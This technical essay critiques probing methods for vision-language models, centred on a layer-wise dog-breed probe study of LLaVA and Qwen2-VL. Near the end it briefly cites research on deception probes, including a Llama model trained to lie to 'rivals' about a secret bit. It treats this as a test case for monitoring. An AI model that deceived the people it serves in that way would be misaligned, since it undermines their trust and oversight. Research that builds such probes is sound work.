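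In a multimodal LLM, the researcher has to choose which weights to randomise. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) randomises text models in two ways, either replacing all the weights or keeping the trained word vectors. In LLaVA, the closest equivalent of the second is to keep the trained encoder and projector and randomise only Vicuna. Random attention would probably copy a scrambled average of the image tokens to the last token, and a linear probe can often undo such scrambling. If this model scored 75% on breeds and the fully trained one scored 80%, most of the trained model's score would come from CLIP and the architecture rather than from what Vicuna had learned. If the randomised model scored near 1%, that would support the opposite conclusion.

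One random network may be unusually good or bad, so comparing the trained model with only one isn't enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe on a randomly initialised BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews with some success, and proposes testing each finding against randomised networks. If k of B random networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). For example, if none of 99 does, p is 0.01.

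*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) places a probe's score between a floor and a ceiling, as Garg does, but takes both from other versions of the model:

emergence = (F1 of the frozen model − F1 of the random model) / (F1 of the fully fine-tuned model − F1 of the random model).

The F1 score combines precision and recall. In this comparison, the study trains the random model's word vectors and output layer and leaves only its transformer blocks random, so the model is a harder baseline to beat than a completely untrained network.

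### Blank, missing and mismatched images

A probe on the last token may read its label from the question. The obvious test is to remove the image, but a text-only prompt also removes 576 positions from LLaVA-1.5's input. Ma and colleagues instead substituted a white image of the same size, which kept the number of image tokens constant. They then extracted new hidden states and trained new probes on them. This second step matters because a probe trained on real photographs might fail on blank ones merely because their hidden states are unfamiliar. (Whether to retrain is also an issue when a researcher changes the prompt.)

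With blank images, probe accuracy for LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 99.8% to 3.2%, and the average across the seven models was 13.7%. These scores are far below the 25% that guessing would give, so a lack of information alone cannot explain them. The training examples came from prompts that the models had answered correctly, while the test examples came from prompts where an added wrong option had misled them. On the test prompts, the blank-image probe for LLaVA-1.5-7B gave that wrong option 0.748 more probability than the true one on average. The probe had probably learned a link between the answer options and the label that held in training but reversed in the test. The real-image result still holds, because a probe that relied on this link would also have failed, but the below-chance accuracy is a sign that the text carries information about the labels.

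The blank-image control is not very informative in Yu and Lee's design because the question never changes. Every blank input produces the same vector, so a probe must give the same answer each time. It would score at chance, and a higher score would indicate a mistake in the pipeline, such as real photographs among the blank ones. The control becomes informative when the wording or the answer options vary with the image.

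A mismatched image tests whether a probe's predictions depend on the image or the text. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) attached unrelated images to 1,000 questions and trained probes on the average projector output of 13 models. The probes identified the category of the attached image 74.4 to 78.5% of the time and the category that the question called for 5.5 to 7.2% of the time, which was near chance. This confirms that the projector transmits information about the image it receives, but the projector has no access to the question, so the probes' predictions could hardly have depended on the text. The test is more demanding at the last token, which can combine information from the image and the question. If a probe there predicted the category that the question called for, a high score on matched pairs would be poor evidence of visual information.

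The reverse swap keeps the image and changes the question. Ben-Ami and colleagues paired two questions about a video with two clips, each containing the evidence for only one of the questions. A readout that doesn't depend on the question must score an AUROC of 0.5 on this design, whatever visual information it uses. Their probe scored 0.727, and changing the question reversed its reading for 66.1% of the pairs. That supports their claim that the signal combines vision and language, although it leaves about a third of the pairs unexplained. A breed probe, by contrast, should give the same answer whatever the question, because breed depends only on the photograph.

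### Near-duplicates and shortcuts

Photographs often come in series. If an owner uploads ten pictures of the same beagle on the same sofa, a random split will usually put some in the training set and some in the test set. Suppose 10% of the test photographs have near-duplicates in the training set, and the probe classifies all of those test photographs correctly. If its accuracy on the rest is 60%, its overall accuracy will be 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 60% = 64%.

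The remedy is to split the data by group instead of by image. Ma and colleagues kept each scene in only one of the two sets, and Ben-Ami and colleagues held out whole videos. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) divided its data by question, because hidden states from the same chain of reasoning resemble one another. For dogs, the group would be the individual animal, or the photographer if the dataset doesn't identify the animal. A clear drop in accuracy under the grouped split would mean the original score partly measured recognition of particular dogs or scenes.

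Even with separate groups, the probe may use a shortcut, a feature that happens to correlate with the label in this dataset, such as the snow behind the huskies or the node colours in Yoshida and colleagues' diagrams. Other shortcuts are invisible to people. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on 47 frozen vision encoders. For several encoders trained on images with text, the classifiers predicted the strength of JPEG compression, sharpening or resizing with more than 80% accuracy.

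These traces matter for LLaVA-1.5 because its encoder, the 336-pixel version of CLIP ViT-L/14, was among those tested. With this encoder, 70.0% of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or not). That was the highest figure among the six encoders for which Ramos and colleagues list it, and the lowest was 53.1%. If most pictures of one breed were taken by professional photographers at dog shows and most pictures of another were taken with phones, a probe could tell the breeds apart by camera type.

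Ramos and colleagues masked the central 95% of each image so that classifiers could not infer the camera from the photograph's subject, and the classifiers still predicted the camera's make better than chance. A breed study can mask the dog instead. If a probe still identifies the breed 30% of the time from the background alone, then 30%, rather than chance, is the appropriate baseline for the full photographs. Researchers can also test the probe on photographs from a source that was not used in training. Saving every image with the same JPEG settings helps less, because traces of earlier processing can remain.

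*Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) directly measures how much camera type harms image retrieval. For each query photograph taken with one type of camera, it searches for pictures of the same thing taken with another type, and calculates how much retrieval changes when the competing images come from a different type of camera. A large difference would show that the camera affects which images count as similar, which is a stronger result than being able to predict the camera.

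The choice of negative examples can also create a shortcut. When Ben-Ami and colleagues drew their "not ready" clips only from before the evidence appeared, elapsed time alone separated the classes with an AUROC of 0.950. This fell to 0.527 when they drew clips from both before and after it, and their probes still worked in all seven models. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) requires a similar baseline for probes that detect benchmark questions in a model's training data. The probe must beat the strongest classifier built without access to the model. For dog breeds, such a classifier might use the picture's file size, camera data and average colour.

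### Repeated runs and description length

A penalised linear probe has a single best solution, so the random seed used to start training should make little difference once the probe converges. The seed used to split the images can matter more. In one of Braun's comparisons, the p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 after the analysis accounted for how much an estimated baseline varied between random splits. A researcher who compares layers should therefore repeat the whole procedure with new splits, including any step that estimates a baseline. If the order of two layers changes from run to run, the results don't support a claim that one is better.

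Even without such noise, some peaks are meaningless. Jiang (2026) notes in *Refit the Probe* that when several layers share the maximum score, the "best" layer depends only on how the software breaks ties. In Ma and colleagues' seven models, the best layer ranged from 0 to 14, although every model exceeded 92% at layer 0, their label for the first block. Jiang also warns that for one family of text models, standard software returns the final hidden state after an extra normalisation step, which may explain a jump at the last point of a profile.

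Description length can distinguish layers whose probes have similar accuracy. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) imagine two people who both have the hidden states. Only one has the labels, and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, sending n labels from K equally likely classes takes n log₂ K bits. With a probe, each label takes only −log₂ p(y) bits, its cross-entropy under the probe, but the sender also has to send the probe.

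Their online code handles this by sending the labels in blocks. The first t₁ labels go without a probe. Both people then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next block, and retrain it on the larger set. If θᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels and there are S block boundaries, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their hidden states, θᵢ),

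where the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1. Take 6,000 photographs of 120 breeds, with block boundaries after 750, 1,500, 3,000 and 6,000. The first block costs 750 × 6.9 bits, or about 5,180. Suppose the probe at layer 10 needs 3, 2 and 1 bits per label in the later blocks, while the probe at layer 20 needs 5, 4 and 1. Both end up equally good, but the totals are about 13,430 and 17,930 bits. The breed is easier to learn from layer 10.

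Voita and Titov also use a variational code, which charges for the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β ∥ α) − E[Σ log₂ p(y)].

Here α is a distribution over weights that the two people agree on in advance, β is the distribution after training, and the expectation is over weights drawn from β. The Kullback–Leibler term grows as the probe's weights have to be specified more precisely. In their experiments, the two codes agreed closely.

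On ELMo's fixed word vectors, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). The online code, however, was longer for the random tags (302 kilobits) than for the real ones (173 kilobits), a difference that accuracy did not show. Code length also distinguished trained from untrained models more clearly than accuracy did. In a second version of ELMo, the contextual layers had random weights. At the first of these layers, tagging accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits.

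In the control-task experiment, which of the two contextual layers had the higher accuracy depended on the random seed, but description length was consistently shorter for the first layer, at 96 kilobits against 115. The same probe's selectivity was higher for the second layer, at 7.9 points against 5.6. These results are compatible because selectivity subtracts how well the probe memorises random tags, while the description length of the real tags measures only how easily the probe learns them. Description length is closer to what a layer-wise profile of breeds is meant to show, but it does not protect against shortcuts, because snow may be what a probe learns fastest.

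| Control | Error it can detect |
|---|---|
| One random group label per breed | Treating a memorised list of breeds as a category in the model |
| Labels shuffled image by image | Label leakage between training and test sets |
| Probes on the encoder and projector | Crediting the language model with the encoder's work |
| Language model with random weights | Crediting training with what the architecture passes along |
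| Blank image or text-only prompt | Reading the label from the prompt |
| Mismatched image | Following the question instead of the picture |
| Split by animal, photographer or scene | Recognising near-duplicates |
| Masked dog, metadata-only classifier, new image source | Relying on background, camera or file format |
| Repeated splits and seeds | Mistaking noise for a difference between layers |
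| Description length | Treating layers as equal when one needs far more data or a more complex probe |

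## What did the dog-breed experiment find?

Yu and Lee's dog-breed experiment was designed to find what kind of processing happens at each layer, as well as where breeds become readable. They trained every probe with the same question, froze it, and tested it on new photographs paired with slightly different questions. If changing one word of the question makes the probe fail at layer 13 but not at layer 3, they reason that the wording must begin to affect how the last token represents the image somewhere between those layers.

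### The photographs and the filter

The photographs come from the dog classes of ImageNet, a public collection of labelled images. Yu and Lee paired every training photograph with the same anchor prompt: "Does this image show an animal? The answer must be always yes or no." They put the prompt into each model's usual template, kept only photographs that got a confident "yes", and trained one probe per layer on the last token.

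Filtering removes photographs, and ImageNet's validation set has only 50 per class, so they moved another 300 per class from the training set to the test set. That gives up to 350 per breed. With 120 breeds, the test set would have up to 42,000 photographs, and at that size the 95% margin of error at 80% accuracy would be about 0.4 percentage points. They don't state the number of breeds or how many photographs the filter removed, but even with 20 breeds the margin would be about one point, unless the filter removed most of the photographs. Luck in the choice of test images is therefore unlikely to explain the largest effect they report.

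The filter confirms only that the model recognised an animal and followed the instruction, which is easy with dogs. A model that mistook every beagle for a basset hound would also pass. When the researchers tested a changed question, they kept only photographs for which the model gave the expected answer to both the original and the changed question. A fall in probe accuracy therefore cannot come from photographs on which the model got the changed question wrong.

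### Three ways to change the question

Every test keeps the photograph and changes the text, so the correct breed stays the same.

Lexical variants are the mildest change. Yu and Lee made two, replacing "image" with "picture" and "show" with "feature". The expected answer is still "yes". They predicted that accuracy would fall at layers that combine visual information with the prompt's particular wording, and hold steady at earlier layers.

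Semantic negation replaces "animal" with "plane", which keeps the sentence's structure but should change the model's answer to "no". If the hidden states at some layer already reflect the coming answer, they should now differ from the "yes" states the probe was trained on, and the probe's accuracy should fall. But the researchers point out that low accuracy could come from either the different answer or the need to compare the dog with a different concept.

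To separate the two, they added an output format variant, which uses the same question but requires the answer as 1 or 0 instead of yes or no. The model has to make the same decision but express it with a different token. They reasoned that while the model is still making the decision, its hidden states should resemble those under the anchor prompt, so the probe trained on that prompt should still work. Once the model is preparing a particular token, the states should diverge and the probe's accuracy should fall.

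### LLaVA-1.5, layer by layer

With the anchor prompt, accuracy rises slightly but consistently at layers 1 and 2, so attention must already be bringing in information that distinguishes the breeds. Accuracy stays relatively stable through layer 4 under the rewordings and the negation.

In layers 5 to 13, small changes to the prompt's wording greatly reduce the probe's accuracy. At layer 13, replacing "show" with "feature" lowers it by about 40%. This is the only accuracy figure in Yu and Lee's text, since they plot the rest as curves, and it could mean either 40 percentage points or 40% of the original accuracy. If accuracy under the anchor prompt were 80%, the original probe would still name the right breed in about 40% of the photographs on the first reading and 48% on the second, so the new verb would have disturbed the breed information without destroying it.

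*Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) gives a rough idea of whether 80% is a realistic starting point. On Stanford Dogs, which has 120 breeds and takes its photographs from ImageNet, linear classifiers trained on three versions of LLaVA's visual features scored between 78.1% and 81.2%. Higher accuracy is possible on the same dataset, since two fine-tuned versions of LLaVA reached 86.5% and 87.6% on short-answer questions. None of these numbers comes from the last token, where a probe could do better or worse, so they can't be used to infer the height of Yu and Lee's curves. They do suggest that much of the breed information was easy to read from the visual features before the language model processed them.

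The accuracy curves for rewording and negation separate around layer 14. In the deeper layers, accuracy after a rewording recovers until it closely matches accuracy under the anchor prompt, but it stays low after the switch from "animal" to "plane". The reworded question still leads to the answer "yes", while the "plane" question leads to "no". If the last token's hidden state in these layers depends mostly on the coming answer, then "show" and "feature" should produce similar states, and "plane" should produce a different one.

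When the answers switch to 1 and 0, the accuracy curve before layer 12 looks like that of another rewording, which makes sense because the text of the prompt has changed. Accuracy then rises from layer 12 to layer 15 and falls again. It would have stayed high, as it did for the rewordings, if the deeper layers represented only the decision, in whatever form. But if they represented only the output token, it is hard to see why accuracy would rise first. Yu and Lee hypothesize that the rise reflects the reasoning that both prompts share, and the fall reflects the preparation of different tokens.

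### Four stages with blurred edges

Yu and Lee infer four stages in LLaVA-1.5 from these curves. In layers 1–4, which they call visual grounding, the last token takes in visual information that does not yet depend on the prompt. Layers 5–11 perform lexical integration, combining the image with the wording of the question. Layers 12–15 perform semantic reasoning, in which the model reaches an answer. Layers 16–32, just over half of the total, perform answer formatting, which turns that answer into a specific output token.

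The boundaries are less exact than these numbers make them look. Elsewhere in the paper, Yu and Lee place integration at layers 5–13, so layers 12 and 13 count as integration in one place and reasoning in another. The one number they report, a 40% loss from changing a verb, falls in this overlap. It occurs at layer 13, which their summary assigns to reasoning, although they treat sensitivity to wording as the mark of integration. In their conclusion, they also describe three stages and add the division between reasoning and formatting afterwards. It is fair to say that they found a transition somewhere between layers 11 and 15.

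Yu and Lee also grow more confident about the final stage as the paper goes on. They first present the explanation of the 1/0 curve as a hypothesis, but their summary of the stages describes the same experiment as confirming it. The names of all four stages are interpretations of accuracy curves, because Yu and Lee did not alter any layer to see how the answer would change.

### LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL

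Yu and Lee repeated the experiment on two other models. LLaVA-NeXT-LLaMA-3-8B cuts the image into finer pieces than LLaVA-1.5 does, so it receives about four times as many image tokens. It also uses LLaMA-3 instead of Vicuna as its language model, and its developers trained it on a larger and more varied set of instructions. Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-7B adapts the number of image tokens to the size of the image and uses a Qwen language model.

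| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in the language model | 32 | 32 | 28 |
| Rewording has little effect | 1–4 | early layers | 1 |
| Rewording lowers accuracy | 5–13 | middle layers | 2–10 |
| Accuracy with 1/0 rises or peaks | 12–15 | 10–15 | 10–20 |
| Rewording recovers, negation stays low | from about 14 | deeper layers | 21–28 |

The two LLaVA models behave very similarly. The main difference in Yu and Lee's numbers is a slightly wider peak under the 1/0 prompt in LLaVA-NeXT. They conclude that the number of image tokens, the instruction data and the language model's original training text each have little effect on the order or position of the stages. This conclusion is reasonable for this pair of models, since all three factors changed together and the curves hardly moved. Their effects could have cancelled out, but that is unlikely.

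In Qwen2-VL, the probes stay accurate under a rewording only at layer 1. Accuracy then drops sharply and stays low through layer 10. Yu and Lee note that grounding and integration together take up about the same number of layers in both families, 10 in Qwen2-VL and 11 in LLaVA-1.5. The models differ more in later layers. Accuracy under the 1/0 prompt keeps rising until layer 20 in Qwen2-VL, 71% of the way through the model, but only until layer 15 in LLaVA-1.5, 47% of the way through. Yu and Lee infer that Qwen2-VL spends more of its depth on reasoning and less on formatting the answer.

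The paper reports that recovery after a rewording appears later in LLaVA than in Qwen2-VL. This doesn't seem to fit its own figures, in which recovery occurs at around layer 14 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5 and at layers 21–28 of 28 in Qwen2-VL. The comparison may use different points, such as the start of the recovery in one model and its completion in the other.

Yu and Lee attribute the difference between the families to the architecture of the language model, but the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the difference itself. Qwen2-VL also differs from LLaVA-1.5 in its pretraining text, its tokenizer (the component that splits text into word pieces), its handling of images and its instruction data. They set pretraining aside because LLaVA-NeXT, with LLaMA-3's pretraining, resembled LLaVA-1.5. But that shows only that one change of pretraining text made little difference,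 and Qwen's could still matter. The architectures are also more closely related than Yu and Lee suggest, since Qwen's developers started from the LLaMA design.

A cleaner comparison would change only the language model. Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*, did much of this for a different purpose. They attached the same vision encoder to Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3.2 language models and trained them on the same image data. Running the dog-breed probes on such a pair would remove the differences in image handling and instruction data. The language models would still differ in both architecture and pretraining, and separating those two effects would require pretraining both architectures on the same text.

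### Which controls does the experiment have?

The experiment uses held-out photographs, a single anchor prompt and the filter on the model's answers. Using two different rewordings makes it somewhat less likely that the result comes from a quirk of one word, although Yu and Lee give a number for only one of them.

The paper reports no control task with random labels, no shuffled labels and no chance level. The experiment does not compare the language model's layers with the vision encoder, the projector or a language model with random weights. It also has no error bars, no repeated training with other splits and no step to separate near-duplicate photographs.

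Many of these omissions matter less here than they would for an ordinary profile, because Yu and Lee's main evidence is the gap between two curves that share the same photographs and the same frozen probe. If huskies tend to appear in snow, for example, the snow can raise both curves, but it is unlikely to cause a 40% loss when "show" becomes "feature" in the question. Near-duplicate photographs or a probe flexible enough to memorise could also raise both curves, but are unlikely to explain the gap.

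The missing comparison with the encoder is more serious for the claim about layers 1–4. The Stanford Dogs scores suggest that these layers may only be copying CLIP's information to the last token, in which case "visual grounding" would overstate what they do.

Another weakness is the small number of prompts. The central result depends on one verb, one noun, one replacement concept and one answer format. "Does this image feature an animal?" is a slightly unusual sentence, and another verb might have reduced the probe's accuracy by 10% or 60%. Testing a dozen paraphrases would have shown how typical the drop at layer 13 is, with little extra work because the existing probes could be reused. Training new probes on the changed prompts would instead have tested whether the breed was still linearly readable at that layer.

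### Does it hold for other models and other tasks?

All three models are now old, and Yu and Lee say limited computing resources kept them to models with seven or eight billion parameters. The labels cover only dog breeds, and no question's answer depends on the breed. A question such as "Which breed is this?" might produce quite different curves in the late layers, because the breed would be part of the answer.

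Yu and Lee also warn that the stages may shift or blur in models that combine images and text differently. Suharitdamrong and colleagues provide some support for this warning. Using models built on a 0.5-billion-parameter language model, they compared the LLaVA design, in which image tokens join the text at the input, with two designs that feed the image in separately at every layer. They measured how similar the image representations were across layers. In the LLaVA design, the representations changed smoothly, with the largest changes in the later layers. In the other two, they changed abruptly, because each layer receives its own projection of the encoder's output, unconnected to the projections at other layers. The study measured the image's representations rather than the last token, so it does not test the four stages. But when the image is supplied again at every layer, there is less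 need for the last token to collect visual information early.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the prompt test on newer models. Yoshida and colleagues found similar trends with their diagram probes in Qwen3-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5-7B, but they did not test whether a probe trained with one question still works with another. Their result therefore supports the claim that layer-wise profiles generalize across models, but not the claim that the four stages do.

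A profile of LLaVA-1.5-7B by Wu and colleagues is the closest thing to an independent check on the layer numbers. They used partial information decomposition, which divides the information about an answer into a part that only the image supplies, a part that only the text supplies, and parts that depend on both. Across six kinds of question, the image-only part fell from between 2 and 8 bits in the early layers to less than 3 bits at the end. The text-only part rose a little, levelled off or dipped in layers 10–15, and then increased sharply in layers 20–32. The general order matches Yu and Lee's account, and the dip covers the layers they assign to reasoning. However, the late increase starts four layers after the point where they say answer formatting begins. The studies also measure different things, so their agreement is encouraging but only approximate.

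In *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, Wang and Xu (2026) studied newer and larger models, ten in all, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Rather than train probes, they shifted the hidden state at the word for an object toward a different location in the picture and checked whether the model's answer about the object's location changed. When the prompt asked for the answer alone, the effect was largest in layers 8–16 of the models with seven or eight billion parameters and in layers 20–32 of the larger ones. These positions are comparable as a share of total depth. If the dog-breed stages also scale with depth, layers 12 to 15 would be the wrong place to look in a model with 64 layers, though a little before the middle might still be right.

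Wang and Xu also kept the question fixed and varied only the instruction about how to answer, much as the 1/0 variant does. Telling the model to think step by step reduced the immediate effect on the answer to almost nothing in eight of the ten models. Rewording seems to have less influence. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested four paraphrases for each task. The main route from image to answer stayed the same every time, but switching between multiple-choice and open answers could change it. A new verb may therefore disrupt a frozen probe at layer 13 while the visual information still reaches the answer by the same route.

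## Does a drop in probe accuracy under a new prompt mark a stage of processing?

Yu and Lee infer stages of processing from the layers where the frozen breed probe fails or recovers under a new prompt. But a frozen probe can fail for several reasons, some of which reveal little about what a layer computes. An example with two breeds and two-dimensional hidden states is enough to show the problem.

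### Shift, swap and collapse

Suppose that under the anchor prompt every photograph of breed A has the hidden state (2, 1) and every photograph of breed B has (1, 2). The probe answers "A" if the first number is larger and "B" if the second is, so it is always right. A new prompt could change the states in three ways:

- **Shift.** The prompt adds (0, 3) to both states, giving (2, 4) and (1, 5). The second number is now larger for both breeds, so the probe always answers "B" and scores 50%. Subtracting the change in the mean state, (0, 3), restores full accuracy. This correction is called recentring.
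- **Swap.** A moves to (1, 2) and B to (2, 1), so the probe is always wrong. Recentring does nothing because the mean is still (1.5, 1.5). A new probe trained under the new prompt would learn the opposite rule and get everything right.
- **Collapse.** Both breeds move to (1.5, 1.5). The old probe can only guess, and so can any new one.

| Change | Frozen probe | Frozen probe after recentring | New probe for the new prompt | One new probe for both prompts |
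|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Collapse | 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% |

Of the three changes, only the collapse destroys information about the breed, but with two breeds the frozen probe scores 50% after either a collapse or a shift. A swap would be identifiable because the probe would score 0%. With 120 breeds, and changes that affect some photographs more than others, a collapse, a shift or a swap could each produce a partial loss like the 40% at layer 13 of LLaVA-1.5.

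### Why a constant shift is enough

A linear probe gives breed k the score s_k = w_k·h + b_k. Suppose the new prompt adds the same vector δ to the last token's hidden state for every photograph. The new score is

w_k·(h + δ) + b_k = s_k + w_k·δ.

The extra term depends on the breed and the prompt, but not on the photograph, so it has the same effect as changing the constants b_k. A prediction flips from breed k to breed j when (w_j − w_k)·δ is larger than the original margin, s_k − s_j. If the shift raises the basset hound score by 3 points relative to the beagle score, the probe will misclassify every beagle whose beagle score was previously ahead by less than 3. A constant shift can therefore reduce accuracy slightly or severely, even though a new probe could identify the breed as well as before.

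Such a shift does not require any interaction between the image and the question. A layer could just add a vector computed from the image to one computed from the question, which would be "integration" only in a weak sense.

The training data make the probe vulnerable to a change of prompt. Every training photograph comes with the same question and the same answer, so the hidden states vary little along directions that encode the wording or the answer. Training therefore does little to set the probe's weights along those directions. A penalty on large weights would push them towards zero, but Yu and Lee mention no penalty, so some of the probe's random starting weights may remain after training.

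AUROC gives an easy check for a constant shift. Such a shift adds the same number to the beagle score of every photograph, so it cannot change how the photographs rank by that score. The AUROC for beagles against all other breeds would stay the same, provided it is computed from the raw scores and not from the softmax probabilities, which also depend on the other breeds' scores. If AUROC at layer 13 stayed about the same while accuracy fell, a shift would be the likely cause.

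### What the dog-breed curves leave open

A change in breed accuracy is only indirect evidence of where the model decides whether the photograph shows an animal, because that question never requires the breed. The model might rearrange its breed information at layer 13 without changing how it makes the decision, or it might make the decision in a layer where the breed information doesn't change.

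Probe accuracy may recover in late layers because the two questions share the answer word "Yes", regardless of how earlier layers handled them. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence from text models answering multiple-choice trivia. It trained probes under one prompt and applied them unchanged to a shorter one. Probes for the correct answer lost 11.1 AUROC points on average, while most probes for the answer the model would choose changed by only a few points. This fits Yu and Lee's view that late layers prepare the output, but it also means that a recovery there is poor evidence about what earlier layers were doing.

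Their filter may add to the recovery, because it removes any photograph for which the new wording changed the answer, and the late states for those photographs would probably differ most. The effect should be small for an easy question about dogs, but it could be larger for the 1/0 format if the model often failed to follow the instruction.

### What the drops do establish

Yu and Lee have a good reply to part of this criticism. If the last token's state at layer 13 did not depend on the verb, the frozen probe would make the same predictions for "show" and "feature". The drop therefore shows that the difference in wording has affected the last token's state by layer 13, whether as a shift or as something more complicated.

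Stable accuracy is weaker evidence than a drop. If accuracy is stable in layers 1–4, the wording may still have affected the hidden states there, because a probe responds only to changes along its own weights. Tsatsos (2026) makes this point about linear probes in general in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Measuring the distance between the hidden states under the two prompts would show more directly where the wording first has an effect, without any probe.

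In the format variant, the model has to answer 1 or 0, and probe accuracy rises in layers 12–15. A shared answer word cannot explain the rise, because the two prompts lead to different words. The rise could come from a shared decision, or from a shift in the last token's state that shrinks as the trace of the wording fades and grows again as the answer word starts to dominate. Either way, the state changes in character around these layers. This is the strongest part of Yu and Lee's case, but the accuracy curve alone does not show that the model reasons there.

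### How probes have fared under new prompts

In the closest test in multimodal models, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026, *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*) trained probes on the last token of Qwen3-VL-8B and the smaller SmolVLM2-2.2B to detect unsafe requests about images. When they replaced or swapped the requests and kept the probes fixed, 6.3 to 32.2% of the predictions on public benchmarks flipped, which suggests that the probes relied on the requests.

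Zhang and colleagues then trained new probes on hidden states from prompts without the real request. On unseen images, including the real request improved AUROC by at most 0.017, and in 12 of 16 comparisons it did not improve it. The text had moved the hidden states without adding anything useful to the ranking, so they call the flips activation shifts. They did not test recentring, so the shifts may not have been constant.

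Another of their experiments is relevant to the term "integration". They built a test in which a request was unsafe only if the scene was hazardous and the user wanted to act on it. Probes on the models' joint states ranked the unsafe case first in 95.8% and 93.0% of the groups, while a rule based on the image or the text alone could reach only 50%. But probes on concatenated image and text states, each encoded separately, reached 93.0% and 85.9%, so most of the signal did not require the image and text to interact inside the model.

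Text models provide more evidence, much of it from probes that classify statements as true or false. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) compared bare statements with statements that followed the question "Is the following correct?" Probes trained separately for each prompt could classify simple factual statements, but their weight vectors were almost at right angles. Probes trained on one prompt and applied unchanged to the other lost accuracy sharply at some layers. A nonsense opening, "Green table running bright", also changed the direction, though less than a real instruction did. A changed direction is therefore weak evidence that the model has begun to process the meaning of an instruction.

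Poulis and colleagues also found something close to a swap. In layers 4–10 of Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUROC of about 0 on negated statements, meaning they ranked nearly every true statement below the false ones. Probes in the middle layers worked well again. The curve resembles Yu and Lee's, with a failure followed by a recovery, but here the failure seems to come from what the probes had learned to detect.

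*Truth is Universal* (2024) describes a geometry that can produce such a drop. A general direction separates true statements from false ones regardless of grammar, while a second direction reverses its sign when the statement contains a negation. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can use both. It fails on negations at layers where the reversing direction dominates, and recovers once the general direction becomes dominant. According to Poulis and colleagues, the reversing direction explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance at layer 7, compared with 0.1 for the general direction. By layer 16, the general direction explained more than the reversing one.

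An instruction can also reverse a probe's output. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 3 that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. False answers then scored higher than true ones on a factuality direction trained without that instruction.

Results for paraphrases vary widely. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), the AUROC of an "honesty" direction fell from at least 0.9997 to between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded questions, even when only individual words changed. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe for correct answers still scored 0.926 on paraphrased answers to new questions, but those paraphrases only added stock phrases such as "Simply put". Rewording each question differently can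 shift each hidden state by a different amount and so disrupt the order in which the probe ranks them.

The training prompt also matters. Across the 2,000 deception probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the layer did. A different anchor prompt might therefore have given the dog-breed probes a different profile.

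### Tests that would separate the explanations

Retraining the probe for each prompt tests whether the information has been lost. If a new probe predicts the breed as accurately under "feature" as the old one did under "show", the information is still there. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) similarly argues that a probe's failure to generalise is not evidence of how generally a model can use its knowledge, and instead uses probes trained on the altered inputs.

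Retraining the probe for each prompt can also mislead. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used 14 different system prompts to instruct Llama-3.1-8B to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Probes retrained on the ally conversations for each prompt had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on the rival conversations, while a single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. In the ally conversations, the true bit and the expected answer are the same, so a retrained probe could learn either. Breed labels avoid this problem because the answer is "yes" for every breed, but Jayabahu's advice to report frozen and retrained probes side by side still applies.

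Recentring the hidden states shows how much of the accuracy loss a constant shift explains. A researcher can estimate the shift, δ, from photographs outside the test set, as the mean state under the new prompt minus the mean state under the anchor prompt. This needs no breed labels if the same photographs appear under both prompts. The researcher then subtracts δ from the test set's hidden states under the new prompt and measures how much accuracy returns.

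Training one probe on several prompts can show that a single linear rule works for all of them. In one of Jayabahu's models, trained by reinforcement learning to deceive rivals, a probe trained only on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival ones, an almost perfect inversion. A probe trained on both kinds, with about twice as many examples, scored 1.000 on the same rival conversations, so the true bit was still linearly readable there. But Jayabahu did not keep the second probe's scores on new ally conversations, so the result does not establish that one direction works in both settings.

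Training a probe on varied prompts does not guarantee a direction that works on all prompts. Lampinen and colleagues included opposite-day prompts in training and obtained a direction that still worked on them, but it reversed on relevant questions during a conversation about whether the model was conscious. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), mixing many templates made knowledge harder to extract with linear probes, though ending every template with the same question reduced this effect. The test set should therefore include wordings that are absent from the probe's training data.

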